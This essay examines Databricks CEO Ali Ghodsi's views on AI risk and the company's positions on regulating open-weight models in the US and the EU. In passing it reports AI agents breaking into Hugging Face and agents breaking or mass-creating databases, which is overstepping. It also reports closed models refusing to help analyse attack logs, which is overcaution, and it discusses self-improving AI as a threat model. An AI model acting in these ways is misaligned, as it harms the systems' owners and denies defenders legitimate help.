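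Ghodsi argues that "we're protected right now" because a dangerous AI would have to reproduce and improve itself, and no model can do this on its own. Producing GPT-4 took a great deal of money and time, and a better model would take more of both. He says that if producing a GPT-4 cost one cent and took one second, a program could make endless variants in a loop, keep the best and repeat, which might lead to "autonomous reproduction".

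Taken literally, the condition is still far from met. The final DBRX training run alone cost $4 million, or 400 million times one cent, and produced a model weaker than GPT-4. Frontier models remain expensive to train in 2026, so cheap training has not refuted anyone who relied on this argument in 2023.

The argument conflates making a better model with copying an existing one. DBRX's weights could be copied over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second in a little over half an hour, and the copy would then need only enough hardware to run on. Anyone may copy an open-weight model and fine-tune the copy for far less than the original training cost. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to train a successor, since there were already many of them. The attack was far from a threat to humanity, but it shows that large groups of agents can cause harm nobody intended even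 while training remains expensive.

The loop could run at prices well above the cent Ghodsi described, as long as somebody was willing to pay. The largest developers pay for new models every few months. If AI agents take over more of the work of designing those models, the improvement he described could happen inside a company, on its budget and with its approval. High costs would still slow the loop and limit who could run it, but they would not prevent it.

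High training costs are also an odd reason to object to compute thresholds. If we are protected because training is expensive, governments have good reason to track the biggest training runs and how quickly the price is falling. The second speaker, probably Rao, partly conceded this when he said restrictions would become relevant "at some point", especially once a model like GPT-4 cost a cent. He objected to starting now because he thought fewer people would then work on the problem.

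"We believe that AGI is already here," Ghodsi told Databricks' annual conference on June 16, 2026, according to *The AGI moment?* (Albertson, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or exceed human abilities. Ghodsi was using his Berkeley laboratory's definition from 2009, which he said current models passed "by leaps and bounds". He estimated that only about 5% of his audience agreed that AGI had arrived, according to a transcript of the speech, *Ali Ghodsi, Co-founder and CEO, Databricks kicks off Data + AI Summit 2026* (2026). His standard for AGI was probably lower than most of theirs.

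Ghodsi thinks the models lack context, meaning knowledge of a particular company's data and habits. Without it, even clever models can't do much of the company's work. In *Context Needed to Reach AGI, Says Databricks CEO* (2026), a Bloomberg interview from the same day, he also said security approvals were the main thing holding back adoption. Both obstacles keep AI agents from doing harm as well as good inside companies, and Databricks sells products to remove the first, the lack of context. Ghodsi told Bloomberg that agents "sometimes" break a database or create thousands of them, and presented this as a reason to buy databases built for agents.

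His firmest statement on risk came more recently, in a September 2026 conversation that a16z published as *Databricks CEO on AI Pacing, Cyber Risk, and the Enterprise*. A CEOInterviews profile covering the conversation reports that he considers the existential risk from AI "close to zero". That phrase comes from a summary that the site's staff produced with AI assistance and then checked, and the summary gives neither a time span nor his reasons. The profile also quotes him as saying that leaders have a responsibility "to not freak people out unnecessarily", and reports his view that AI will take decades to change society fully, as electricity did when it replaced steam.

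If the 2023 argument was Ghodsi's, he went from thinking the risk somewhat higher than Rao did to thinking it almost nil, over three years in which models improved enormously. That could be reasonable, since people who work with a technology every day sometimes find that it behaves better than they had feared. But his reason in 2023 was that powerful models were hard to produce, and that reason has become weaker since, so he needs a new one for a lower estimate. Slow adoption isn't enough, because a criminal can start using AI immediately even if offices may take decades to reorganise around it.

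An existential risk that is "close to zero" may also be large enough to matter for policy. Most people would call one in a thousand close to zero, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Ghodsi can fairly ignore existential risk when choosing between policies if he means one in a billion, but not if he means one in a thousand. His estimate also leaves out disasters short of extinction, such as a pandemic that killed fifty million people, which would still justify a good deal of testing.

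According to the CEOInterviews profile, however, Ghodsi calls cyber attacks a real and growing threat, and says that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack has shrunk from years to hours. He also has a commercial interest here, though that isn't a good reason to dismiss the warning. Databricks launched a security product called Lakewatch in 2026 and agreed to buy Panther Labs, whose software helps companies detect attacks.

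The warning, however, is in tension with leaving models unregulated. Attackers are already breaking the law, so another rule against using AI to attack computers would add little. The two main options left are to strengthen defenders or to make developers check what their models can do before attackers get hold of them. Ghodsi, who sells defensive tools, may think the first makes the second unnecessary, particularly when capable open models are already on so many machines. But to argue that, he would have to compare what models let attackers and defenders do, even if regulation covered only applications.

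## Databricks in the US and EU policy debates

At Cerebral Valley in November 2023, Eric Newcomer asked whether any country would really ban open models. The answer in Newcomer's transcript, almost certainly Ghodsi's, was "I don't know. I hope not." Ghodsi said there were "serious talks" and that, from what he had heard behind the scenes, opponents of open source were ahead in some countries, which he didn't name.

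Newcomer then asked whether Databricks had a position on President Biden's two-week-old executive order. The speaker who replied, probably Ghodsi again, did not quite take one. He said the order had not settled "whether open source is going to be allowed or not", and he hoped that any law that followed would leave open models alone.

He had read the order correctly. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, a job that fell to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's July 2024 report recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them for the time being.

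President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Congress had turned any of it into law. In June 2026 he signed an order reviving the kind of pre-release safety review he had abolished, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. Neither administration has imposed the ban on open models that Ghodsi worried about in 2023.

### Joining the AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, about three weeks after the Cerebral Valley summit. The group's launch announcement lists more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including NASA, CERN and Hugging Face. The University of California, Berkeley, where Ghodsi is an adjunct professor, is on the list, but Databricks is not. Databricks announced in *Furthering Our Commitment to Responsible AI Development Through Industry and Government Organizations* (February 8, 2024) that it had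 "recently joined" the group.

At about the same time, the AI Alliance set up a policy working group to publish members' opinions on topics including "regulation on applications", according to its announcement of the group. In its launch announcement, the Alliance had also promised material on "precision regulation", IBM's phrase for rules aimed at particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

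This is probably the closest link between Databricks and the principle people associate with Ghodsi, but it is weak. The group planned to discuss the topic, which isn't the same as endorsing the principle, and its announcement doesn't mention Databricks. The company joined an organisation with a broad purpose and dozens of other members.

In the same February post, Databricks said it was working with the US government's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST had set up to develop reliable ways of measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy. A government that wanted to require safety tests would need such measurements, so Databricks was helping with the groundwork for regulating models while belonging to a group that campaigned for openness. These positions are compatible, since a company can want good tests without wanting a law that makes developers pass them. Databricks didn't say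 whether it wanted such a law.

In the post, Databricks also promised a copy of its data platform to the National AI Research Resource, a US project to give academics shared computing power, data and software. Ghodsi had complained to Ben Horowitz a few months earlier that academics lacked GPUs, a problem that Databricks' software, though useful, wouldn't have solved.

### California's SB 1047

The biggest American fight over regulating models took place in California in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care that the model didn't help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down.

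The shutdown duty alarmed developers of open models because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators later limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. But the duty of care still covered versions that other people had fine-tuned, so a developer might reasonably have kept its weights private to avoid that liability.

The AI Alliance raised concerns about the bill in May 2024 and later supported a veto. In its statement on the veto, it argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary ones. The burden would have come later than this suggests, with the next generation of open models or the one after, because existing ones fell below the bill's threshold for training compute. Meta's largest open model that summer took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well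 under half the threshold, and Databricks' DBRX was much further below it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection is close to the argument for regulating applications.

The Alliance's statement names neither Databricks nor Ghodsi. Databricks was presumably content to remain a member, but the statement is weak evidence of the company's views and weaker evidence of Ghodsi's. His 2023 remarks don't show what he thought of SB 1047 either, because he was attacking a ban and the bill wasn't one.

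California has since taken a less confrontational approach to open software. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 state law that required operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteer-maintained versions of Linux, a free operating system, often have no user accounts through which to collect them. After the volunteers and others objected, legislators exempted software whose licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

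Slater argues that duties should match what each party knows and controls. He doesn't conclude that open projects should escape regulation. For open-weight models, his principle would be a reason against making developers monitor downloaded copies. But it would allow a rule that developers test a model before release, when they have the only copy and can still decide not to publish it.

### The EU's partial exemption

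Ghodsi may have had the European Union in mind when he said that the anti-open camp was winning somewhere. EU governments were then negotiating the AI Act, and one of the last big disputes was whether to regulate general-purpose models. Within days of the summit, France, Germany and Italy were jointly resisting binding rules on such models, arguing that the risks lay in applications, not in the technology. They got only part of what they wanted, since the final Act regulates both general-purpose models and applications.

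The Act gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights and details of the model's design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training data summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data or compliance with copyright law.

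Developers lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk under the Act. The law presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. By the rule of thumb that puts DBRX's training compute at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with 100 billion active weights would exceed the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Its developer would then have to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It would also have to protect the model against theft, which makes little sense if anyone may download it.

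The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which it will normally treat a model as general-purpose, PPC Land reports. MosaicML's MPT-7B, at about 4 × 10²² FLOP, would have fallen below that threshold, while DBRX would have been above it, at about a quarter of the computation that triggers the systemic-risk rules.

DBRX would probably have had the same paperwork in Europe as a closed model, even though Ghodsi's press release called it open source. Its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Databricks, and under the guidelines, limits of that kind disqualify a model from the exemption. Databricks released DBRX before these duties began, so whether it qualified was never an urgent question for the company.

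The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer may publish the weights of a model of any size if it does the required work, so none of this is a ban. But if a model turns out to be really dangerous, the duty to reduce risks could amount to a ban on publishing it, because the developer would have to rely on safeguards that keep working in the published weights, and those are still immature. Whether that is a fault in the law depends on how many models turn out to be this dangerous.

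Neither Ghodsi nor Databricks seems to have commented publicly on how the Act treats open models. *AI Regulation is Coming*, from the software trade association BSA, describes a session at Databricks' annual conference, held while the Act was still under negotiation. A BSA policy director was to explain the proposed rules, followed by a presentation on how Databricks' products could help customers comply. Databricks was treating the law at least partly as something its customers would pay for help with.

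Databricks has less at stake in these rules than it would if it regularly published large models, because the duties fall mainly on a model's developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer that fine-tunes an open model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

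European policy has also become friendlier to open models than Ghodsi's remark suggested. The EU's latest open-source strategy makes open software central to its plans for technological independence, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet*. One reason is the cost of the alternative. The think tank cites an estimate that building a world-leading closed model would cost Europe more than €800 billion over three years.

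### The letter of July 2026

The question of limiting open models came back in Washington after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The release prompted policymakers to talk about a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5.

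Officials had already considered several restrictions. One was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to an Axios report that PPC Land summarises. Colleagues worried about innovation had blocked all the restrictions, but some of those colleagues had since left. The executive order would have directly affected Databricks, which was about to start hosting K3 for its customers.

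"Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared on July 24. It had 25 signatories that day, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026), and more than 270 by August 3. Databricks is on the August 3 list that Microsoft published. Press accounts name only some of the original 25, not including Databricks, so it may have signed later.

The letter asks the US government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and says that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful copying. (Databricks had been less relaxed about its own model. The DBRX licence forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve any other large language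 model.)

The letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that developers lose control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The last point is close to Ghodsi's complaint in 2023 about trusting two or four companies.

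The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which sounds like a preference for acting after something has gone wrong. But they don't say in the letter whether a mandatory test before release would count as a premature restriction. A company could sign the letter whether it supported or opposed such testing, so we can't tell Databricks' position from its signature.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios. Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. In a post for Anthropic, he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle such questions, with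 an exemption for the less capable models that start-ups and universities build.

New evidence on the second claim emerged that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the logs of the attack because the material looked dangerous, so the company used open models on its own machines. This is a good example of what the signatories meant, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, since an attacker could run the same open models with equally little interference. Closed developers could also fix this problem by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less.

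### What Databricks stands to gain

Anthropic's critics said it was protecting its business. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. Amodei denied that this had ever been his goal. The same suspicion applies to the companies that did sign, and Axios observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights.

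Databricks fits that pattern because it earns money when AI agents use its platform to reach a company's data, and cheaper models let customers use agents more. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task costs $9 for the model and $1 for the data platform. A customer with $1,000 can afford 100 tasks, and the platform earns $100. If an open model does the same work for $1, the same budget pays for 500 tasks and the platform earns $500. Some customers would keep the savings instead, but Databricks clearly benefits from competition among the companies that make models.

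Neal Hannan, an associate general counsel at Databricks, made a similar point on a panel in March 2025, according to *SXSW Retrospective*, a summary by the law firm MoFo. Asked about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Hannan acknowledged the worry about American economic dominance but thought that cheaper models would benefit everyone by spreading the use of AI. Hannan also said that Databricks prioritized helping customers choose and fine-tune models over releasing the largest ones.

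Open-weight models handled 7.3% of businesses' token traffic in July 2026 and 30.9% in November, according to Databricks AI Index figures reported in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). TIME reports that Databricks' revenue was already growing by 80% a year in June. The company was therefore growing quickly before most of that shift, while its customers still relied overwhelmingly on closed models.

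They still use closed models for more than two-thirds of their tokens, and closed models' share of spending must be higher. If a token from an open model cost a ninth as much as one from a closed model, roughly the ratio in Digital Today's comparison, open models' 31% of tokens would account for only about 5% of spending. Databricks also sells access to closed models, and in 2025 it made deals with Anthropic and OpenAI that press reports valued at around $100 million each. If open models were banned, Databricks would lose some growth and a good argument in price negotiations, but it could still sell access to closed models.

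Databricks also depends on a closed model for part of its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its strongest cyber models to find and fix flaws without giving them the weights. The Next Web describes this as Anthropic's alternative to publishing. Ghodsi told TIME, "If you're using old weapons, you're dead," and said that using the top models for cyber defence was now non-negotiable.

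If that is right, it supports both sides of the argument over the letter. Databricks has shown that a defender can get a very capable model without anyone publishing its weights. But Databricks got that model because Anthropic chose to give it access, and a small software company without that access has to defend itself with whatever it can buy or download.
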